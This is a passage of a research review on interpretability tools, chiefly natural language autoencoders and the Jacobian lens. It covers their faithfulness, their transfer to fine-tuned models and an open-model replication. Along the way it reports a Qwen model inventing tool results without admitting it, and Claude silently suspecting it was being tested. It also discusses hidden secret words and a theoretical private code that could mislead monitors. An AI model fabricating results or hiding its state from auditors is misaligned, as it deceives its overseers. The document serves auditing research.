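Bazzani, an Anthropic Fellow, and Mossing, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the original NLA paper, did the most thorough rebuild, on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. They asked Qwen to infer the age group of a blogger, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen used poorly when asked directly. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the explanations for these questions.

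They also found that using a single layer was too limiting. On six Taboo models, the NLA revealed the secret word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. On their other tests, a version that received activations from 28 layers at once did about as well as the standard one or better. Adding a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens improved guesses about a book's period. Giving the AV 12 neighbouring activations also improved these guesses, but it then copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

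### What similar FVE scores show

The FVE scores show that the training procedure transfers well to three open families, to targets from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and to hybrid models such as Qwen3.6. The scores are much weaker evidence that the explanations are equally good, or that one family is easier to explain than another.

One reason is that the FVE compares the error with a baseline, the spread of the target's activations around their mean, which differs between models. The figures for the Qwen3.6-27B rebuild imply a baseline of about 0.45, while the Qwen3-1.7B developer used 0.78. If both measured errors on the same scale, an error of 0.109 would give an FVE of 76% on the larger model and 86% on the smaller one. The FVE also depends on the formula used for the baseline. Hugging Face's *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, which describes a rebuild on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, estimates that another common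 formula would add about 10 percentage points. The Qwen3-1.7B page quotes 0.375 for Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B NLA, half the official figure, presumably because of a different baseline or different test text.

FVE is also what training optimises, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the released NLAs are validated by the same measure. A high score confirms that training succeeded, but it doesn't directly measure what the text reveals to an auditor. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than either Haiku model throughout training, yet its NLA did best on four of the five tasks.

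Bazzani and Mossing found a similar mismatch within single training runs. Every score on their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but they got worse at identifying the period of a book and at mentioning a plausible method behind Qwen's answer to a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction improved. The AV can write only a limited number of words, so it may have dropped these details in favour of others that helped the AR more.

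Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave all four released NLAs the same task, which allows a better comparison. They added and subtracted activations, as in the old word-vector example where king − man + woman gives queen, and gave the result to each AV. When the activations came from the words themselves, between 80% and 87% of the explanations named the expected fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. The four NLAs therefore seem to handle the meaning of a single word about equally well. They differed more when the activations came from the chat template after the word. At the line break before the model's reply, only the Llama version still named the expected word reliably, in 87% of cases.

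### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Most models an auditor examines are fine-tuned versions of a few originals, and training a new NLA for each would be expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs transfer well between fine-tunes, although they did not study this carefully. They usually build an NLA from an early version of a Claude model, and it appears to work on the pretrained model and other versions too.

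Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this on the four open NLAs. For each target, they used 20 copies that Torrielli had fine-tuned to hide a Taboo word, and they applied the original NLA without any changes. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

activation shift = average of |fine-tuned activation − original activation|² / variance of the original activations

The table shows the median shift and the average change in FVE, on prompts about the secret word and on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 is about the usual spread between unrelated neutral prompts.

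| Target | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The Qwen and Gemma NLAs still worked well on the fine-tuned models. The increases in FVE do not necessarily mean that they read the fine-tuned models better than the originals, because fine-tuning may have made the activations more uniform and so easier to reconstruct. Llama's NLA did much worse on the Taboo prompts. Llama's activations had moved furthest, and its NLA also lost more FVE than the others for the same amount of movement. Its FVE on those prompts was still comparable to that of the Qwen NLA on the original Qwen. The FVEs for the original Llama and Qwen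 must therefore have been much further apart on these prompts than the 0.80 and 0.752 reported on their model cards.

The amount of fine-tuning matters more than these results suggest, since all the Taboo models were only lightly fine-tuned. The Qwen NLA also worked on a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a more conversational style and on three versions trained on harmful advice. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has the same Qwen2.5 name, size and architecture as Qwen2.5-7B, so a match on all three doesn't guarantee that an NLA will work.

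A good FVE on a fine-tuned model also doesn't guarantee that the explanation mentions what changed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged AVs to 12 Taboo models, three for each of four base models. The secret word appeared in the explanations at only 14% to 27% of token positions. An auditor could easily miss the word by reading a single position, but has a good chance of finding it by reading many.

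## Tests of whether the explanations are true

An explanation of an activation is faithful if its claims are true of the model's state and come from the activation. Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889", and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation at the last token. The explanation can fail in three ways:

- **A false claim about the text.** The explanation mentions the Statue of Liberty.
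- **A claim read off the text.** The explanation mentions the Eiffel Tower. This is true, but it may only reflect text inversion, which also affects activation oracles.
- **A claim from the explainer's own knowledge.** The explanation mentions Gustave Eiffel. The explainer is a language model and knows the name, whether or not the model under study had it in mind.

Researchers can find false claims about the text by checking them against the text. Text inversion and borrowed knowledge are harder to detect because they can produce true statements, so researchers need control experiments. The reconstruction score does not directly test for any of these three problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the score tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a wrong explanation can contain enough.

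### False details in Claude's explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text resembling pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the explanations into separate claims and checked each one against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims still fitted the theme. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

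Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for the last 10 tokens of each passage, and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. They therefore read explanations for themes and repeated claims, and give little weight to a detail that appears once. But repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent explanations would be, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same model describes them all.

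They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although one would expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

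### Reconstruction and truth on open models

On open models, the rate of false claims has tended to rise during training. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's code and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Claude Opus 4.8 judged its explanations of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims. The share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) reached 0.70.

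They then changed the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. In one run, every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from all the explanations within 100 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the whole summary, the share of explanations that mentioned it fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so remarks that didn't help reconstruction took up space that more useful words could have filled.

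False statements were much harder to remove. When Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false, the final NLA had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one. Training raised the share of its claims that were true only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Two NLAs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when one makes ten times as many true claims as the other.

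*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the standard training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open model from another family. A Qwen model wrote the warm-start summaries instead of Claude, so the pattern does not depend on Claude's summaries. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared each claim with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. It left out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.

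A combined index of false or unsupported claims and writing defects rose as the FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78 on Qwen, 0.96 on Gemma and 0.90 on Apertus. These correlations need some caution because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, and the index gives half its weight to writing defects. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose when measured separately.

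Lek and colleagues also evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure how much useful information an explanation contained, they gave the judge only that explanation and asked it about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and other properties.

| Target | Accuracy on questions about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
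| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The explanations were useful even though most of their claims were unsupported. During training, they also became more useful for distinguishing between two very similar texts that give different answers to some question. So as reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more information about the text, but their statements did not become more accurate.

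Comparing Claude with Qwen also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, but its claims were true far more often than those of Zhang and Turner's Qwen NLA. This is weaker evidence than the false warm start, because the two studies used different judges and texts, and FVEs from different models are not on the same scale.

Better reconstruction did not bring fewer false claims in any of the four families where researchers followed training (Claude, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus). The evidence is uneven, because the most direct test, the false warm start, used only Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B cover only the finished NLAs, not how the truth of their explanations changed during training. The two larger models had fewer unsupported claims than the two smaller ones, possibly because of size or differences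 in training.

### How a false text can reconstruct an activation

One reason is that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was trying to make every statement false, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. Deleting paragraphs revealed the same imbalance in the forum study of Gemma-3-12B explanations. That study also found that activations at whole words were easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks, probably because a space reveals less about its context than a word such as "rhythmic".

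The general meaning of the text also does much of the work, as Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found by testing which claims the reconstruction depended on. The test changes one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, passes both versions to the activation reconstructor (AR), and compares the scores:

grounding of a claim = score of the original explanation − score with that claim changed

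Explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims had a grounding above 0.05. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. These figures are lower bounds, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The explanations' score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. A probe recovered specific facts from the activation about a third as accurately as the gist. The activation verbalizer (AV) may therefore be making up details that it cannot find in the activation.

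In principle, the AV and AR could also share meanings for words that differ from the ordinary ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses this possibility to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee true explanations. If the AV swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every explanation, and the AR swapped them back before reconstructing the activation, the reconstructions and their score would stay the same, but readers would get the opposite impression. The proof doesn't show that this happens in practice.

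In small artificial models, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, the reconstruction did come to depend on false wording in all five ordinary training runs. Dingeto then replaced the AR with one that had not trained with the AV. The share of false wording that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful.

The evidence for private codes in full-size models is weaker. Paraphrasing and translating Claude's explanations had revealed little sign of them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared the released ARs with independently trained ones. The independent AR read the explanations no worse on Qwen2.5-7B but somewhat worse on Gemma-3-12B, so private codes may play some part on Gemma. They cannot explain the high rate of false claims on Qwen.

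### Text or model state

A true explanation is useful for auditing only if it contains information that the transcript doesn't. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. Li and colleagues tested LatentQA, the forerunner of activation oracles, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations. The tests asked about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

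On these questions, an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that read the text was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the LatentQA explainer that received activations. Patchscopes scored 38%. On Ministral-8B, the ordinary copy scored 68% and LatentQA scored 61%. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that an explainer has extracted anything from the activations except the question's subject.

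Li and colleagues then showed that text inversion is a practical way to answer the questions. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method matched or beat the LatentQA explainer on four of the six kinds of question.

NLAs have a related weakness. They usually identify the right conversation but do not recover enough detail to replace the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each one, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two altered claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts using an NLA explanation or the transcript. The paper measures success as

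gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence).

A judge that scores 0.4 with explanations from the wrong conversations can improve by at most 0.6, so if it scores 0.7 with the right ones, its gain is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Methods that read Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58% to 74% when they only had to pick the right conversation. When the judge had to separate the true account from close rivals, its gain from the explanation was 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcript. Replacing the NLA with an activation oracle gave a gain of 19%.

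The cause of this loss is disputed. Dingeto suggests that specific facts are mostly missing from the activation, while the monitorability paper holds that the activation carries the conversation's details. The two studies used different texts and tests, so both may be partly right.

Facts about the model's processing are a more useful test, because the transcript doesn't reveal them. For example, when a prompt contains a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, researchers can test whether the hint caused the model's answer by running the model again without it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges could infer little from them about its influence.

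Bazzani and Mossing tried a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the mark, they attributed the error to the mark. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, they classed it as an ordinary mistake. The NLA's ability to distinguish the two kinds of error did not improve after the first 100 steps of training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped.

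They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. The probe result makes this less convincing as a general account, because in at least two models the information was in the activations but missing from the explanations. However, the tasks differed, and there was no comparable probe for Qwen3-8B.

Other results are more encouraging. Qwen3-8B inferred facts about authors and books better from NLA explanations than from the text itself. Copying words from the text is unlikely to explain this, because Bazzani and Mossing had removed documents that directly implied the answer. But the AV is a trained language model and could have combined clues in the activation to reach a conclusion that Qwen had not reached.

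Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the conversations in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the result as fabricated. A judge mistook honest results for fabrications about 1% of the time. The outcome varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA. A careful reader of the transcript could presumably also suspect a fabrication after seeing the tool fail.

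Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested claims about the state of Claude Opus 4.6 by changing that state indirectly. They measured the share of explanations suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested. This share was 4% in ordinary coding sessions and above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, Claude never voiced suspicion. Steering Claude towards a representation of being tested raised the share, and steering it away lowered the share. Making prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

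These results are good evidence that the explanations track Claude's suspicion, but they do not show that the percentages are accurate. In one evaluation, the explanations showed less suspicion than Claude's written reasoning did, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a long response.

### Knowledge supplied by the explainer

An explainer can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from what the activation contains. To separate the two, Li and colleagues used PersonaQA, their benchmark of invented people. The target, a Llama model, had learned the biographies, but the explainer had not. The LatentQA explainer named the person's country correctly 72% of the time when the invented facts fitted what the names suggested, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. It was better at giving the facts that the names suggested than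 the ones the target had learned. When both the people and their attributes were made up, it scored zero on every question.

They also tested the opposite case, in which the explainer had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful explainer should have found nothing about them in the target's activations, but the tested explainer gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers could be guesses, since each question had at most 10 possible answers, but an auditor reading them would wrongly conclude that the target knew the facts.

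The failure to recover the shuffled and invented facts is less conclusive. On a later version of the task, a linear probe did about as badly as the explainers, so the facts may have been hard to read from those activations. Li and colleagues also did not test NLAs, and activation oracles, which came later, recovered some invented facts.

The same question arises for NLAs because the AV starts as a copy of the target. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Explanations sometimes named the study, although it was not in the NLA's training data. The AV had inherited knowledge of the study from the audited model, so the name may have come from the AV's weights rather than the activation. The explanations still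 gave the auditors a useful lead, since the audited model had the same knowledge, but they were weaker evidence that the model was representing the study at that moment.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their improved Qwen3-8B NLAs for 50 more steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking the explanations against the text and several possible continuations. True, specific claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. The extra training substantially improved accuracy on claims that could be checked against the text. The NLAs became somewhat worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to the activations, but their performance on the other tests did not drop meaningfully.

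Using this reward throughout training worked less well. False claims became rarer, but mostly because the explanations became vague. One explanation changed from naming a specific Korean language club to describing an "academic event or presentation announcement". Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the reward only at the end. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, because the judge could not check them. Training this way may therefore make an NLA more accurate about the text but not about the model.

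Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. An ordinary AR returns a single vector, so it can overlook information that rules out some possible activations without changing their average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation consisting of the word "horizontal" leaves only the first two, but their average is still (0, 0). For vectors of length 1, the smallest expected squared error is

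2 − 2|m|,

where m is the average of the remaining possibilities. The error is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, and the AV gets no reward for it.

The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are plausible. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so including the word now improves the reconstruction.

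Flow-NLA produced a smaller share of unsupported or contradicted claims than ordinary training in all three model families: 72% instead of 84% on Qwen2.5-7B, 61% instead of 78% on Gemma-3-12B, and 73% instead of 81% on Apertus. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Accuracy on questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point. Flow-NLA's reward, like the ordinary one, doesn't check claims against the text, so the theory does not explain why the claims became more accurate.

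In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately used text inversion. Their method reconstructs the source text from one activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. To improve the first step, they sampled several reconstructions and trained the reconstruction model to prefer those that preserved the meaning, details, names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, with a copy of Llama doing the reconstruction, this raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method they tested. On Mistral-Small-24B, the score rose from 0.473 to 0.587, compared with 0.516 for the best earlier method.

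On 250 short clinical summaries, the method gave a false patient name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for LatentQA, activation oracles and a related method. It gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it avoided errors mainly by leaving names out. The false-name rate was already 6% before the preference training, which suggests that the improvement came from separating reconstruction from question answering. After the preference training, accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information, and accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. More than a quarter of the reconstructions from Llama also became highly repetitive. Because the method aims to recover the input text, it does not show what the model has inferred from that text.

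Dingeto first tried rewarding the AV for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward increased, but a separate audit found no improvement, because the AV had mainly learned to structure its sentences differently. A second approach, RECAP, changes the model under study by adding small linear classifiers during its training. These classifiers have to read chosen facts from the activations, which encourages the model to keep those facts readable. In the artificial models, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, they did so 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. A developer could use RECAP before releasing a model, but an auditor who applied it to a downloaded model would be changing the model they wanted to examine.

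## The Jacobian lens on Qwen and other open models

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models, so they can invent details. A lens multiplies an activation by fixed matrices and ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Its output is a list of words rather than an explanation, so it can't contain a false sentence, but the reader has to work out what the words mean.

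### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a middle-layer activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit-lens scores = W_U norm(h)

Here h is the activation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The explainer *J-Space* applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unspoken word the intermediate. At the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

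The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores "spider" along the same direction that produces the word at the output. This is roughly true in late layers and less so in early ones. It fails completely in some model families, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to earlier work cited in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the coordinates of the final layer. To find the translation, researchers measure how a tiny change in each number of the middle-layer activation would change each number of the final one. The table of these effects is called the Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

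J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over many prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards

J-lens probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The result is one matrix J for each layer. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. On the same Gemma prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. Later layers showed "legs" and "claws".

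A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream shows what averaging over prompts does. Suppose the output score for "spider" is the first number of the final activation and the score for "eight" is the second. The middle-layer activation is (1, 2), so the logit lens ranks "eight" first. Now suppose the Jacobians on two prompts are

prompt A: (1, 1 / 1, 0)  prompt B: (1, 1 / −1, 0)

with a slash between the rows. Prompt A turns the activation into (3, 1) and prompt B turns it into (3, −1). The average Jacobian, (1, 1 / 0, 0), gives (3, 0). The effect on "spider" is the same in both prompts and survives the averaging, while the effect on "eight" depends on the prompt and cancels. The lens therefore picks out words that an activation generally disposes the model to say, whatever the context.

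Averaging over later tokens matters because models often compute something well before using it. In the earlier Michael Jordan example, the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A Jacobian restricted to the current position would mostly miss this. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that single-token versions of the J-lens only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's own comparisons, so most of the advantage comes from the later tokens.

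An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It tends to output the answer too early, because anything correlated with the answer helps the prediction. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the further processing that would turn "spider" into "eight".

### The workspace claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) uses the J-lens to argue that Claude reasons with a small set of word-like directions in its middle layers. Each word in the vocabulary has such a direction, called its J-lens vector. In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (1, 1).

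In their main causal test, they measure how much of the "spider" vector and of the "ant" vector an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they did this at every token of the question about the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

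Because the "spider" vector might already contain some of the "8" vector, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

Some of what Claude does doesn't depend on these vectors. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Yet when they split the representation of an intermediate step that Claude didn't state into its J-space part and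 the much larger remainder, swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of answers, and swapping the remainder redirected 28%.

The J-space lies in the model's middle layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switch to the next output token. The paper calls the layers in between the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

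Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, welcomed the comparison. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the result a landmark in consciousness research but also lists differences from the human brain. For example, the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four, though many of the 25 may be facets of the same idea. Nanda accepts that Claude has a working memory for intermediate steps and takes no strong view on the analogy with the brain. An auditor can do the same, because the lens is useful if it shows those steps, whether or not the analogy holds.

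### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda ran the replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each because their activation vectors have very large norms. Anthropic had used 1,000 prompts, but its tests suggest that even ten give a lens almost as good. The three also had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer.

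| Experiment | What it tests | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | whether an English word appears, and matters, while the model answers in another language | replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typo | whether the correct spelling appears at a misspelled word | replicated |
| Association | whether a passage evokes a concept it never names | low scores, but related words ranked high |
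| Holding a concept in mind | whether a concept appears when the model has to think of it while copying an unrelated text | moderate success |
| Verbal report | whether a swap changes what the model says it was thinking of | weak but positive effect |
| Layer bands | whether the layers fall into distinct groups | four or five overlapping bands, less clean than Claude's |
| Two-hop recall | whether swapping the intermediate changes the answer | worked weakly, and swapping the answer worked better |
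| Poetry | whether the model plans a rhyme | failed |
| Arithmetic | whether intermediate results appear and matter | failed |

Nanda counts the association test as a success, because the scoring accepted only one word per passage and the lens often ranked other sensible words near the top. The reading tests support his view that the core claims held up, but the causal evidence on Qwen is more limited than on Claude.

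The two-hop result is the most important example. For Claude, the strongest sign of step-by-step reasoning was that the intermediate swap took effect before the answer swap. On Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the intermediate. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy. For example, in "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. A model could then work out in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would also swap part of "Paris". Harder questions with unrelated intermediates and answers would settle this, but only if Qwen can answer them without writing out its reasoning.

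The multilingual swap worked, though it has a similar weakness. As Nanda notes about the Claude version, words for the same concept in two languages probably have similar vectors, so changing one may partly change the other.

The failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities, but each also has another possible cause. For rhymes, the circuit-tracing work on smaller Qwen3 models found that they mostly retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of the line, so there may be no plan for the lens to find. For arithmetic, the cause may be Qwen's vocabulary. In Anthropic's best example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49. Qwen has no single token for 21, so the lens could miss it even if Qwen had computed it.

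Testing a larger model would help to separate these explanations. The team also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an MoE model. This lens did reasonably well on their tests, though they did not check it closely. If rhyme planning appeared in the larger model, limited ability would be the likely reason for its absence in the 27B model.

### Chinese tokens that ask what a sentence means

Qwen's Chinese tokens, many of which stand for whole phrases, also let the team find behavior that the Claude paper does not describe. Qwen seemed to be identifying what kind of text it was processing. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed 什么意思 ("what meaning") and similar tokens, followed shortly by "song" and "poem". The unexpected line break suggests that the sentence is verse.

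Nanda, Blank and Bhatia call these interpretative meta-tokens. They found four. The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. When they added text that made the genre clear, the meta-tokens became less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

One experiment tested whether the meta-tokens matter by steering Qwen away from them. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. Steering reduced how often Qwen recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay, even among answers that stayed coherent and on topic.

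This evidence is preliminary. It comes from only six prompts, which the team chose because the meta-tokens were prominent in them. Steering at a single token did nothing, and removing the directions instead of steering against them was largely ineffective. Strong steering can also damage a model in ways that a coherence check misses. The tokens may mark confusion without helping to resolve it.

Nanda suspects that English-centred models have similar representations, but that the lens cannot show them because no single English token means "what does this mean". A readout for phrases could test this. The *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* page offers one for Qwen3.6-27B, called the template lens. It compares each activation with directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "what this means".

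### Comparing layers and models with CKA

The layer bands in these studies come from a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Two layers may store the same words in different coordinates, so comparing their vectors directly would be meaningless. CKA compares the relations between the words instead. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, applies it to the J-lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens. One first subtracts the average vector and then makes a table K of the product of every pair of vectors, calculated in the same way as a probe's score. The similarity of two tables is

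CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (|K₁| |K₂|)

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ multiplies matching cells and adds up the results, and |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared cells.

Suppose one model has the centred vectors cat = (2, 1), dog = (1, 2) and tax = (−3, −3). The dot product of cat and dog is 4, and the dot product of each with tax is −9. Rotating all three vectors changes their coordinates but not their dot products, so the CKA between the original and rotated sets is 1. If a second model swaps the vectors for cat and tax, so that dog is close to tax instead of cat, its CKA with the first model is 223/730, or about 0.31.

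Two lenses fitted separately to the same model have a similarity of about 0.997 in Elie's measurements, so differences between fits are negligible. This seems to hold at much larger scale. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* used separate texts to fit two lenses to Inkling, an MoE model with about 950 billion parameters, and their median similarity at the same layer was also 0.997. Different open models compared at the same relative depth have a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7.

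Models from different developers therefore arrange their J-lens vectors in partly similar ways. It is less clear how strongly this supports a shared workspace, because some of the similarity may come from the unembedding. Every J-lens vector combines the Jacobian with the unembedding, and any two competent language models probably have unembeddings in which "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "tax". A CKA of 0.6 also doesn't mean that one model's vectors would work in another, since CKA doesn't depend on the coordinates each model uses.

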